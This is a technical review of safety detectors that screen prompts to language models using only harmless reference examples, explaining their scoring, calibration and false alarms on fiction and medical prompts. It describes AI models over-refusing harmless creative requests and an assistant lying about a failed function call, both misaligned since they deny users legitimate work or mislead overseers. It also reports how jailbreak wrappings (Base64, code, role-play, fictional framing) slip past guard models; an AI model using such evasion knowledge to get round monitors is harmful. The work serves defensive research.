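# False positives in baseline-based safety detectors, and multi-domain reference sets as a remedy

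## How a detector built on harmless examples works

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, often use a second program to screen what users type before it reaches the model. Many of these programs learn from labelled examples of harmful requests. Others learn only from harmless ones. Their builders collect ordinary prompts, called the reference set or baseline, and measure how those prompts vary. The program then flags any new prompt that falls too far outside the usual range. Researchers call this general technique out-of-distribution (OOD) detection because it detects inputs unlike the reference set, whether or not they are harmful. These detectors mainly target jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safety training. Their characteristic error is the false positive, a harmless prompt that the detector flags.

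A detector's reference set might contain everyday instructions, such as requests to convert a recipe to metric units, summarise an article, draft a polite email to a landlord, or explain how a mortgage works. A novelist might then make a legitimate request for a scene in which a lodger strangles his landlady, narrated by the lodger without remorse. The detector, which has no rules about fiction or violence, measures how far this request is from the reference examples and compares that distance with a cut-off.

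### From prompt to verdict

The detector turns the prompt into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and compares this vector with the reference set. It then condenses the comparison into one score and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

The vector is usually either a text embedding or a hidden state. A text embedding comes from a separate encoder, a network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses text embeddings for T3, a detector that models what typical safe prompts look like. Its reference set holds about 40,000 prompts, drawn equally from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which are public collections of everyday instructions much like those assumed in the novelist's case. A hidden state is the vector that the protected model itself computes for a token (a word or piece of a word)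 at a given layer. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial systems do not give to outsiders. For that reason, *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an external encoder for its detector, which guards models that accept images as well as text.

A prompt of fifty tokens has fifty hidden states at every layer, so a detector's builder must choose which to use. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses the last token's hidden state at a middle layer, which is the model's state just before it starts to reply. For one of the paper's detectors, which also uses harmful examples, averaging over all tokens instead lowered the AUROC (a measure of separation on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect) from 97.7% to 72.7%. Averaging can still work in another design. *AdaptiveGuard*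 (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) averages the token vectors from the second-to-last layer of a small GPT-2 model and reports catching 95.5% of jailbreaks of unfamiliar types. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks how far the hidden states lie from a harmless reference distribution while the model writes its reply.

For the novelist, this first step may matter more than any later one. An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, so it may not separate a strangling in a novel from a real one. Researchers who use hidden states hope that the model's own processing already distinguishes a fictional scene from a real plan.

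### Four scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the centre of the reference set, in units of how much the reference set varies in each direction. Write $z$ for the vector of the new prompt, $\mu$ for the mean of the reference vectors and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix, which holds the spread along each axis and the correlations between axes. Then

$$D_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

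In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents the length of a prompt and the second represents how violent its subject is. Suppose everyday instructions vary a lot in length but hardly at all in violence, so the reference set, centred at (0, 0), has a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, with no correlation. A long but bland request at (4, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 4/2 = 2. The murder scene, which is of ordinary length, is at (0, 2) and has a Mahalanobis distance of 2/0.5 = 4. It is farther from the centre by this measure even though its straight-line distance is only 2, compared with 4 for the bland request.

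If the reference points follow a normal distribution, the share of them beyond distance $t$ is $e^{-t^2/2}$ in two dimensions, so 99% lie within about 3.03. With the threshold set at that distance, the long request passes, because about 13.5% of the reference prompts lie at least as far from the centre. The murder scene is flagged, because only about one reference prompt in 3,000 lies as far out as it does. The calculation doesn't measure harm, and the scene exceeds the threshold because the reference prompts vary little in that direction.

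Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the directions rarely have names. The geometry also changes. Ganguly and colleagues measured how far 10,000 Alpaca embeddings with 1,024 coordinates lie from their mean, and the distances closely follow a chi distribution with 1,024 degrees of freedom. For that distribution the average is about 32 and the 99% threshold about 33.6. Hardly any prompt sits near the centre. Nearly all of them occupy a thin shell, and the gap between an average prompt and a flagged one is some 5% of the distance. Small shifts therefore count. In the same paper, scaling by the spread made a large difference to the separation of 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones: AUROC was 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 for ordinary distance. (The harmful side of that comparison is toxic text, which is an easier thing to spot than a disguised request.)

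The Mahalanobis score assumes that harmless prompts form a single, roughly elliptical cloud, densest in the middle. If half the reference set is cooking questions around (−3, 0) and the other half is programming questions around (3, 0), the mean falls in the empty gap between them. A prompt there gets the best possible score even though it resembles nothing in the set.

The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour avoids this. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, worked on image classifiers, where a standard test of normality rejected the Gaussian assumption for the vectors of every class. Their method scales each vector to length one, sorts the reference vectors by distance from the new one, and takes the k-th distance as the score:

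$$r_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2 .$$

The method uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour rather than the nearest, so one stray reference prompt cannot make a whole region count as harmless. It assumes nothing about the shape of the cloud, but it does assume that every kind of harmless prompt has at least k close neighbours in the reference set. It agrees with Mahalanobis distance on the two-dimensional example, where about fifteen of 1,000 reference points would fall within half a unit of (4, 0) and most likely none within half a unit of (0, 2).

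Neither distance works better in every test. In one image test, Sun and colleagues set the threshold to pass 95% of familiar images. On average, Mahalanobis distance also let through 37.94% of unfamiliar images, and the nearest-neighbour score let through 29.15%. The results varied widely between image sets. Mahalanobis distance let through only 9.24% of the pictures from a set of house numbers but 83.50% from a set of scenes, while the nearest-neighbour score let through 27.97% and 47.84%. In the jailbreak test at the end of this section, Mahalanobis distance does better than the nearest-neighbour score.

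Perplexity needs no comparison of vectors. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text, token by token. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives every actual token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a detector by fine-tuning a language model on safe conversations, so that the reference set ends up in the model's weights, and then using the average perplexity per token as the score. This assumes that harmless text is predictable to a model fine-tuned on harmless text. Averaging is a weakness because it dilutes the effect of a few unlikely tokens. In a text of 100 tokens where 95 have a probability of one in ten and five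 have a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity rises only from 10 to about 12.6. Feng and colleagues saw this dilution in real conversations, where the score worked on extreme flattery, which runs through many words, but did poorly when an assistant lied about a failed function call in a few words of a long exchange. Because the score measures predictability, a murder scene in plain, fluent prose may also score lower than a scrambled jailbreak, so perplexity and embedding distance can give different results for the same request.

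The last score, reconstruction error, comes from an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it on the other side. Builders train it on harmless examples only. If $v$ is the input and $A(v)$ the rebuilt version, the score is the mean squared difference

$$E(v)=\frac{1}{m}\lVert v-A(v)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

with $m$ the number of coordinates. The network learns the regularities of the harmless examples because it has no room to store everything else. The assumption is that harmless inputs share regularities that harmful inputs break. Nian and colleagues apply this in an unusual way. They had GPT-4o turn written content policies into short unsafe concepts (for privacy, "data breaches" and "phishing attempts" among others), and for each prompt they compute how closely it matches every concept on the list. The autoencoder then learns the pattern of matches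 that safe prompts produce. A prompt with an unfamiliar pattern gets a high error.

### Where the threshold comes from

A score becomes a verdict only with a cut-off. Calibration, the choice of that cut-off from the scores of known prompts, usually works by quantile. The builder takes harmless prompts that played no part in fitting the detector, scores them and decides what share of false alarms to tolerate. With 1,000 such prompts and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and the eleventh highest score. Feng and colleagues write the rule as

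$$P_{x\sim\text{safe}}\big(S(x)>t_\alpha\big)=\alpha,$$

where $S$ is the score, $t_\alpha$ the threshold and $\alpha$ the tolerated share. They use $\alpha=0.01$ and 2,160 safe conversations, so about 22 of these exceed the threshold. Sun and colleagues suggest a looser setting, in which 95% of familiar data pass and 5% do not. An empirical quantile of this kind replaces the theoretical figure of 3.03 from the example, and it needs no normal distribution.

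The calibration prompts should be separate from the fitting prompts, because a detector fits its own examples too well. In the nearest-neighbour method, for example, a reference prompt is its own closest neighbour, at distance zero. Ganguly and colleagues split their reference set in half to avoid this bias.

Sample size also matters, because a 1% threshold depends on the few most extreme harmless prompts. With 100 calibration prompts, it depends on only one. With 2,160, it depends on about 22, and chance alone could put the true false positive rate anywhere from roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. Adding prompts from the same source shrinks this error but doesn't show how often the detector will flag harmless prompts from other sources. A threshold that flags 1% of recipes and emails may flag a very different share of murder scenes.

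### Measuring the errors

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags. The detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

Unlike the false positive rate (FPR) and the detection rate, precision depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a detector with an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 90% receives 10,000 prompts in a day, 100 of them harmful. It flags 90 harmful prompts and 99 harmless ones, so its precision is 48%. On a laboratory test with 100 prompts of each kind, the same detector flags 90 harmful prompts and 1 harmless one, for a precision of 99%. Balanced tests like this are common in the literature, so a high precision in a paper is a poor guide to how many flagged users in a real service did anything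 wrong.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many papers report it as a percentage. If two harmful prompts score 5 and 3 and three harmless ones score 4, 2 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is about 0.83.

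FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts. It measures how often a detector this sensitive flags legitimate users' prompts, and it can rank detectors differently from AUROC. Ganguly and colleagues compared two guard models (language models trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe) on OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe prompts that look risky. DuoGuard had a better AUROC than the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 (0.931 against 0.891), but its FPR@95 was about three times as high (43.5% against 14.8%), so choosing by AUROC alone would have led to more false alarms at that sensitivity.

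Older work on images uses "false positive" in the opposite sense. Sun and colleagues treat familiar data as the positive class, so their "FPR95" is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when 95% of familiar images pass. A low FPR95 therefore means few misses, but it does not measure false alarms in the sense used here.

### Detectors that learn from both kinds of example

A one-class detector is built from harmless examples alone. Most deployed alternatives also train on harmful ones. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. A guard model is a language model, usually smaller than the one it protects, that reads the text of the prompt or reply. Both learn a boundary between examples labelled harmless and examples labelled harmful. Feng and colleagues, for instance, trained their guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe.

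A one-class score rises with an input's distance from the harmless examples, whether or not the input is harmful. A classifier instead extends its boundary into regions where it had no examples, so it may label either a strange but harmless request or a new kind of attack as safe.

Like a detector built on harmless examples, a probe or a guard model outputs a number, and someone has to choose the cut-off. Feng and colleagues set the cut-off for their guard models at the same 1% quantile of safe conversations that they use for their Mahalanobis and perplexity scores. A narrow set of harmless calibration prompts can therefore put a classifier's threshold in the wrong place too, even if the classifier was trained on thousands of attacks.

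Some detectors use both safe and unsafe examples. The Mahalanobis score of Yang and colleagues measures a prompt's distance to the mean of the safe training prompts and to the mean of the unsafe ones, and keeps the smaller distance. A prompt gets a high score only if it resembles neither group, so the score detects novelty. An ordinary bomb-making question gets a low score because it resembles the unsafe prompts, and the classifier that runs alongside must detect it. Contrastive detectors instead subtract one distance from the other.

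### The case for harmless examples alone

Ganguly and colleagues' central argument is that training on attacks requires a list of attacks, which is always out of date. An attacker has to find only one wording outside the classifier's training data, while the defender has to keep extending the list. A detector built on a description of normal use doesn't need such a list. Nian and colleagues add the practical reason that most organisations have a written policy about harmful content but no large collection of jailbreaks.

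There is good evidence that catalogues become outdated. Yang and colleagues took 100 unsafe requests in plain English and rewrote each with three jailbreak methods. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 72% of the plain requests, 50% of those wrapped in a role-play template, 20% of those placed inside program code, and 12% of those encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The sample is small, but the fall from 72% to 12% is far larger than chance would explain.

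Feng and colleagues ran a more controlled version. They kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data and then tested for them. They set every threshold to give 1% false positives on familiar safe conversations. A guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind and an average of 31.3% across the seven unseen kinds. It caught none of the insecure code. Adding a Mahalanobis score raised the average for the unseen kinds to 38.1%, a real but modest gain. The false positive rate on unfamiliar safe conversations can't be inferred from the 1% figure.

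The argument assumes that harmful prompts look unusual, since the detector would otherwise miss them, and that unusual prompts are mostly harmful, since it would otherwise flag people like the novelist. Ganguly and colleagues defend the first assumption at length, arguing that adversarial prompts have to depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plainly true of Base64 strings but much less clear for a harmful question in polite, ordinary English. The insecure-code conversations are evidence against the assumption, since the combined monitor of Feng and colleagues still caught only 1.8% of them.

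Whether a jailbreak looks unusual may depend on the layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts lie close to openly malicious ones in a model's shallow layers and drift toward the harmless region in deeper layers. A detector that measures distance only at a single deep layer could therefore miss jailbreaks. At each layer, the paper's detector ranks harmless and malicious reference prompts by their distance from the prompt being tested and records the rank of the nearest harmless one. It flags the prompt if its sequence of ranks departs from the usual harmless pattern.

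The second claim, that unusual prompts are mostly harmful, is defended far less. Building a one-class detector does not test it, because the builder never has to look at a harmless prompt from outside the reference set.

### A near-perfect score from 414 samples

An experiment in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* shows how well the simplest version can do. Before presenting its own method, the paper tries a plain one-class detector on the test that Nian and colleagues used for JailDAM. The reference set is 414 samples, or 80%, of MM-Vet-v2, a collection of harmless image-and-text questions that tests the general abilities of vision-language models. The remaining 20%, about a hundred samples, serve as the harmless test prompts. The attacks come from three other collections, MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K,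 and the detector trains on none of them.

The vectors are hidden states from layer 16 of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They have 4,096 coordinates, which causes a difficulty that the two-dimensional example does not have. The covariance matrix of 414 points has a rank of at most 413, so it has no inverse and the Mahalanobis formula breaks down. The standard repair is to blend the matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

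$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\lambda)\,\Sigma+\lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I ,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the blend. The experiment uses a regularised estimate of this general kind. One consequence deserves attention. In more than 3,600 directions the harmless samples show no variation at all, and the regularisation alone determines how heavily a step in one of those directions counts.

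Detectors that did not use harmful examples scored higher than those that did. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 99.36%, distance to the nearest neighbours (k = 3) reached 96.38%, and JailDAM reached 95.50%. Among the detectors that draw on harmful examples, GradSafe, which examines the model's gradients, reached 85.13%, and the guard model LLaVAGuard reached 75.51%. Access to the model's internals helped but was not essential, since Mahalanobis distance reached 97.70% on embeddings from a separate encoder, FLAVA.

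A method from introductory statistics, using 414 examples and no training, outperformed every specialised system in the comparison. The paper attributes this mostly to the design of the test. Every harmless test prompt came from MM-Vet-v2, the same collection as the reference set, and every attack came from somewhere else, so a detector that only recognised MM-Vet-v2 questions would have scored just as well. A two-dimensional projection of the hidden states shows the MM-Vet-v2 questions in one cluster and the attacks in others, clearly separated.

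## Why harmless but unusual prompts are flagged

Unlike the MM-Vet-v2 test, real traffic also contains harmless prompts that resemble nothing in the reference set. A one-class detector tends to flag these prompts even when it is fitted correctly.

### Novelty and harm

A service that screens prompts wants to know how likely a prompt $x$ is to be harmful. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p_h(x)}{\pi\,p_h(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_s(x)},$$

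where $\pi$ is the share of harmful prompts in the traffic, $p_h(x)$ is how common prompts like $x$ are among harmful ones, and $p_s(x)$ is how common they are among harmless ones. A one-class detector has no estimate of $p_h$. It treats a low $p_s$ as a sign of harm, which is wrong wherever $p_h$ is lower still. Hardly anyone asks for a sonnet about customs tariffs, but people with harmful aims ask for one even less often, so the request is almost certainly innocent. The detector would still give it a high score.

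The detector's estimate of $p_s$ is also off, because it describes the reference set rather than harmless prompts in general. Novelists ask for murder scenes fairly often, but such requests almost never appear in a collection of recipes and emails, and the detector has no other source of information. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* describes this as confusing malicious intent with "mere distribution shift", and reports that JailDAM's precision fell sharply when the test included unfamiliar harmless questions.

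Distance is not even a reliable measure of novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue this for image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A distance score measures how far an input's features lie from the training features, but an input from a new source can have features close to them. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the two overlapped in its feature space, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. This failure is a miss rather than a false alarm, but it matters here because a verdict of "harmful" rests on two weak inferences, from distance to novelty and from novelty to harm.

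Computer security had the same problem before language models existed. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) cites Forrest and colleagues on how a narrow profile of normal behaviour can flag legitimate variation. Schwarz also cites Hofmeyr and colleagues on a monitor of privileged programs that could miss the misuse of credentials. Such a detector can flag an employee for doing something new but miss an intruder who has a valid password.

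### What the 1% threshold guarantees

Calibrating the threshold to a 1% false positive rate does not necessarily stop the detector from flagging harmless but unusual prompts, because the proof behind that rate holds only under a certain condition.

Suppose the builder has scores $V_1,\dots,V_n$ for $n$ harmless calibration prompts, and a new prompt arrives with the score $V$. The conformal p-value is the new prompt's rank, counted from the top, as a share of all the scores:

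$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: V_i\ge V\}}{n+1}.$$

With 999 calibration prompts, a threshold of $p\le 0.01$ flags a new prompt if its score is among the ten highest of the thousand. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts, it is equally likely to take any of the thousand places, so the chance of a flag is 10 in 1,000 (ignoring ties). The chance would be the same for a detector that scored prompts at random.

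It does need exchangeability, which means that someone who saw the thousand scores in shuffled order could not tell which belonged to the new prompt. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) requires that no score have a privileged role in the comparison. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore states the bound on false positives only for "a fresh sample from the clean-data distribution".

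A murder scene does not come from the same distribution as recipes and emails. Its score will usually be near the top, so an observer could pick it out of the shuffled list more often than chance allows. The 1% figure therefore does not apply to it, and the calibration data does not provide one that does. In a sense, the detector has not made a mistake. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define the test as one of whether a new sample belongs to the same distribution as the reference data, and the murder scene does not. The error occurs when a service treats that result as a finding about harm.

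Lee, Popov and Ren (2025) discuss almost exactly this case in *Full conformal novelty detection*. They note that if a builder collects harmless prompts from a subset of people, those prompts may look different from a general user's harmless prompts, and the guarantee no longer holds. Their guarantee concerns the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged prompts that are harmless, but it depends on the same condition. They correct for the mismatch by weighting each reference prompt by how much more common such prompts are in real traffic than in the reference set. This requires knowing the ratio, which a builder might estimate if, say, students are over-represented. The correction cannot help with a kind of prompt that is missing from the reference set, because there is nothing to weight.

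Even a perfectly representative calibration set guarantees only the average false positive rate over all harmless traffic, so the rate for one kind of prompt can be much higher. If 2% of that traffic is fiction, a detector could flag 40% of the fiction and about 0.2% of everything else and still meet an overall target of 1%, though the service would be nearly useless for novelists.

### Small variance, large distance

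Neither argument so far depends on which score the detector uses. Mahalanobis distance adds a difficulty of its own, which is easiest to see when the formula is written out direction by direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use the form

$$D_M^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $y_i$ is how far the new vector lies from the mean along the $i$-th principal direction of the reference data and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the reference data along it. The smaller the variance, the more a given deviation adds, which is why the murder scene crossed the line in the two-dimensional example.

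Engineers who monitor machinery rely on this property. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) points out that a few directions explain most of a process's ordinary variation and that the distance rises more steeply along the rest. This works well for a pump, because a healthy pump has a narrow range of states and movement in an unusual direction suggests a fault. Harmless prompts vary more widely, and a direction may have low variance in the reference set only because of where the builder got the prompts.

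Kamoi and Kobayashi measured how much low-variance directions contribute to detection. They used Mahalanobis distance to detect photographs of house numbers given to an image classifier trained on ten kinds of object. The network's final layer has 512 directions, and the first nine explain about 70% of the variance. The AUROC was 93.92% with all 512 directions and 88.09% with only the first nine, slightly below ordinary Euclidean distance. With only the other 503 it was 94.05%, so the low-variance directions were enough on their own to match the full set. A classifier restricted to those 503 directions named the object correctly 20.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the first nine, which shows that they contain little of what the network uses to recognise objects.

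These percentages come from images and can't be assumed to hold for text. The mechanism is algebraic, though, so it applies to any vector. If every reference prompt is in English, the directions that distinguish languages have almost no variance, and a recipe in Swahili may score very high just because of its language. The same could happen with verse, very long prompts or a request written entirely in dialogue. With few reference prompts, the effect becomes partly arbitrary because regularisation sets many of the variances, as it did in the experiment with 414 samples.

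The detector can also flag a prompt for small deviations in many directions. In the idealised case of 1,024 normally distributed directions, the squared distance averages 1,024 and the 99% threshold is about 1,132. Suppose some harmless kind of prompt differs from the reference set by one standard deviation in 110 of those directions and matches it in the rest. A shift of that size is unremarkable in any single direction, but each one adds 1 to the average squared distance. The average rises to 1,134, so the detector flags about half of these prompts.

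A builder with only harmless prompts cannot tell which narrow directions matter for harm and which only reflect that the reference prompts are short, polite and in English, so the builder cannot simply ignore the irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues tried the equivalent on four image classifiers, keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. However, they needed the unfamiliar images to choose the directions, and a choice that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

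### An example with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose a detector's scores for reference prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is then 2.33. Suppose also that harmless creative prompts have a mean score of 2 because they are unfamiliar and a standard deviation of 1.5 because they vary more, and that harmful prompts have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

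A creative prompt exceeds 2.33 if it lies more than $(2.33-2)/1.5=0.22$ standard deviations above its own mean, which happens about 41% of the time. A harmful prompt exceeds it if it lies no more than 0.67 standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 75% of the time. The builder might respond by raising the threshold:

| Threshold | Reference prompts flagged | Creative prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
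|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 41% | 75% |
| 3.00 | 0.1% | 25% | 50% |
| 4.00 | under 0.01% | 9% | 16% |
| 5.49 | practically none | 1% | 0.6% |

The threshold has to rise to $2+2.33\times1.5\approx5.49$ for the detector to flag only 1% of creative prompts, and it then catches less than 1% of harmful ones. Above a threshold of 5, it flags a larger share of creative prompts than of harmful ones because the creative scores are more spread out.

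This detector's AUROC is about 0.98 for separating harmful prompts from the reference prompts, but only about 0.71 for separating them from the creative prompts. Changing the threshold trades missed harmful prompts against false positives, but it can't remove the overlap between the scores of harmful and creative prompts. Real detectors may have more or less overlap.

### Probes trained on both kinds of prompt

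Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that a probe trained on both harmful and harmless prompts often has the same problem, even though the harmful examples give it some information about $p_h$. They hypothesized that probes learn surface patterns that happen to distinguish the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones, rather than harmfulness itself.

One study trained probes to classify prompts from the last token's hidden state in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, accuracy exceeded 98%. Probes trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections did much worse on three collections they had not seen. They caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard test sets, and flagged between 5% and 21% of Dolly's harmless prompts.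 Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from missed harmful prompts, though flagging up to 21% of ordinary instructions is also a serious problem.

Poor transfer is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Wang and colleagues also compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. Within familiar collections, these classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A probe can therefore do well on such a test using only vocabulary and phrasing.

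In the more telling experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful prompts with innocent ones of the same grammatical shape, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models still flagged between 63% and 92% of these cleaned prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned versions of AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their innocent meaning, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. Much of the flagging was evidently due to how the requests were worded. Particular words mattered too. The false positive rate was between 40% and 80% on the safe half of XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

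The cleaned prompts are artificial, and some are not quite English, so the 63% to 92% range does not estimate what real users would experience. The experiment is still convincing as a controlled test of what the probes respond to. The models did much better than their probes. When asked directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time.

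Later work suggests that Wang and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that learning surface patterns is inherent to probing. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes for a different threat, instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads. The position of a text in the conversation and the lengths of the texts were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, without any use of the model. Standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like injections. When Kale and Vishwanath added such look-alikes to the training data, labelled harmless, and changed nothing else about the probes, the rate fell to between 3% and 16% in applications the probes had seen.

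In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where the same alarming words occur in harmless and harmful questions. On held-out XSTest questions, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so they used information beyond vocabulary. On other collections, the advantage was as small as 0.03 for some models, and the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

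A legitimate request's topic, like its wording, can cause a probe to flag it. Schwarz fitted a simple probe to AdvBench and Alpaca for each of five models, then tested it on 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, with both requests in a pair on the same topic. With their thresholds unchanged, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones. They flagged few legitimate requests on XSTest, contrary to what Wang and colleagues found, which suggests that sensitivity to alarming words depends on how the probe is built. In the three models where Schwarz tried training on labelled pairs, the probes could tell the harmful requests from the legitimate ones. The hidden states therefore contained the necessary information, but separating attacks from everyday instructions had not required the original probes to use it.

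Like one-class detectors, probes can flag harmless prompts that are unusual. Alpaca differs from AdvBench in harmfulness, but also in topic, tone and phrasing, and a probe trained to separate the two datasets may use any of these differences. An unusual harmless prompt that resembles AdvBench in the features the probe uses is classified as harmful.

### Why fiction is a special case

A recipe in Swahili is new to an English reference set but otherwise has little in common with a harmful request. Fiction and role-play, however, are often both new to the reference set and close to harmful material. Crime novels need killings, thrillers may need bombs, and villains have to sound convincing. A reference set of everyday instructions contains almost nothing on these themes and little with dialogue, a narrator or an assigned character. Prompts for such writing are therefore far from the harmless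 examples in both subject and form, in roughly the same direction as harmful prompts.

*GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier, notes in its error analysis that some harmful requests also use fictional narratives or role-play personas.

This makes the usual remedy for unfamiliarity, adding similar prompts to the reference set, less reliable. Adding Swahili recipes lowers their scores and should hardly change the scores of harmful prompts. Adding violent stories lowers the novelist's score, but it may also lower the score of a harmful request written as a story. In the invented example, the creative mean moves from 2 towards 0, and part of the harmful distribution shifts in the same direction.

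The text of a prompt also doesn't always determine whether it is harmful. Schwarz writes the correct label as a function $H=h(T,I,C)$ of the text, the person's intent and the context of use, such as whether a security analyst has authorisation. A detector receives only $T$, which is nearly always enough for a question about mortgages. But when a prompt asks for a scene in which a chemist explains a poisoning to her apprentice, the text may not show whether the person wants the drama or the chemistry, and a detector with better geometry would still lack that information.

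Writers can sometimes get a refused prompt accepted by stating that its content is fictitious. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that an OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts after a filter classed them as cyber-attack content. Some refused prompts went through on a second attempt, and others only after the testers stated that the content was fictitious. These cases are few, and the companies' filters are probably trained classifiers, not one-class detectors. With a one-class detector, such a statement could make a flag more likely, because it makes the request a little more unusual if no reference prompt contains one.

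## Measured false alarms on fiction and other unfamiliar requests

A reference set can lack many kinds of harmless prompt besides fiction. Researchers have measured false alarm rates from zero to over 90% on medical images, company emails and the text that software tools return to AI agents. They have studied fiction much less, and the little evidence available comes mostly from harmless prompts included in tests of something else.

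### Medical images

JailDAM, Nian and colleagues' detector, flags prompts that its autoencoder reconstructs badly. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports a two-stage retest. The researchers first trained the autoencoder on 80% of MM-Vet, a collection of general image questions, and tested it on the other 20% and on attacks from MM-SafetyBench. Without retraining the detector, they then added harmless inputs from VQA-RAD, which pairs medical images with questions about them, and written instructions from Alpaca to the test.

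| Harmless prompts in the test | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet only | 0.9126 | 0.9491 | 0.9762 |
| MM-Vet, VQA-RAD and Alpaca | 0.7057 | 0.5692 | 0.9452 |

The detector still caught about 95% of the attacks, but it raised about 76 false alarms for every 100 attacks it caught, up from about 5.

Part of that increase comes from the second test having more harmless prompts, which lowers precision even if the detector works equally well. AUROC is a better guide here. When a test combines several harmless sources, its AUROC is the average of each source's AUROC, weighted by number of prompts. The fall from 0.9126 to 0.7057 therefore means the detector was much worse at separating the new prompts from attacks than at separating MM-Vet prompts from attacks.

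The medical questions caused most of the false alarms. Their average reconstruction error was 0.166, compared with 0.099 for the familiar MM-Vet questions and 0.158 for the attacks, so they looked slightly more suspicious on average than the jailbreaks. The Alpaca instructions were also absent from the training data but had lower errors, which the paper attributes to their simplicity. An unfamiliar source therefore does not always raise the error.

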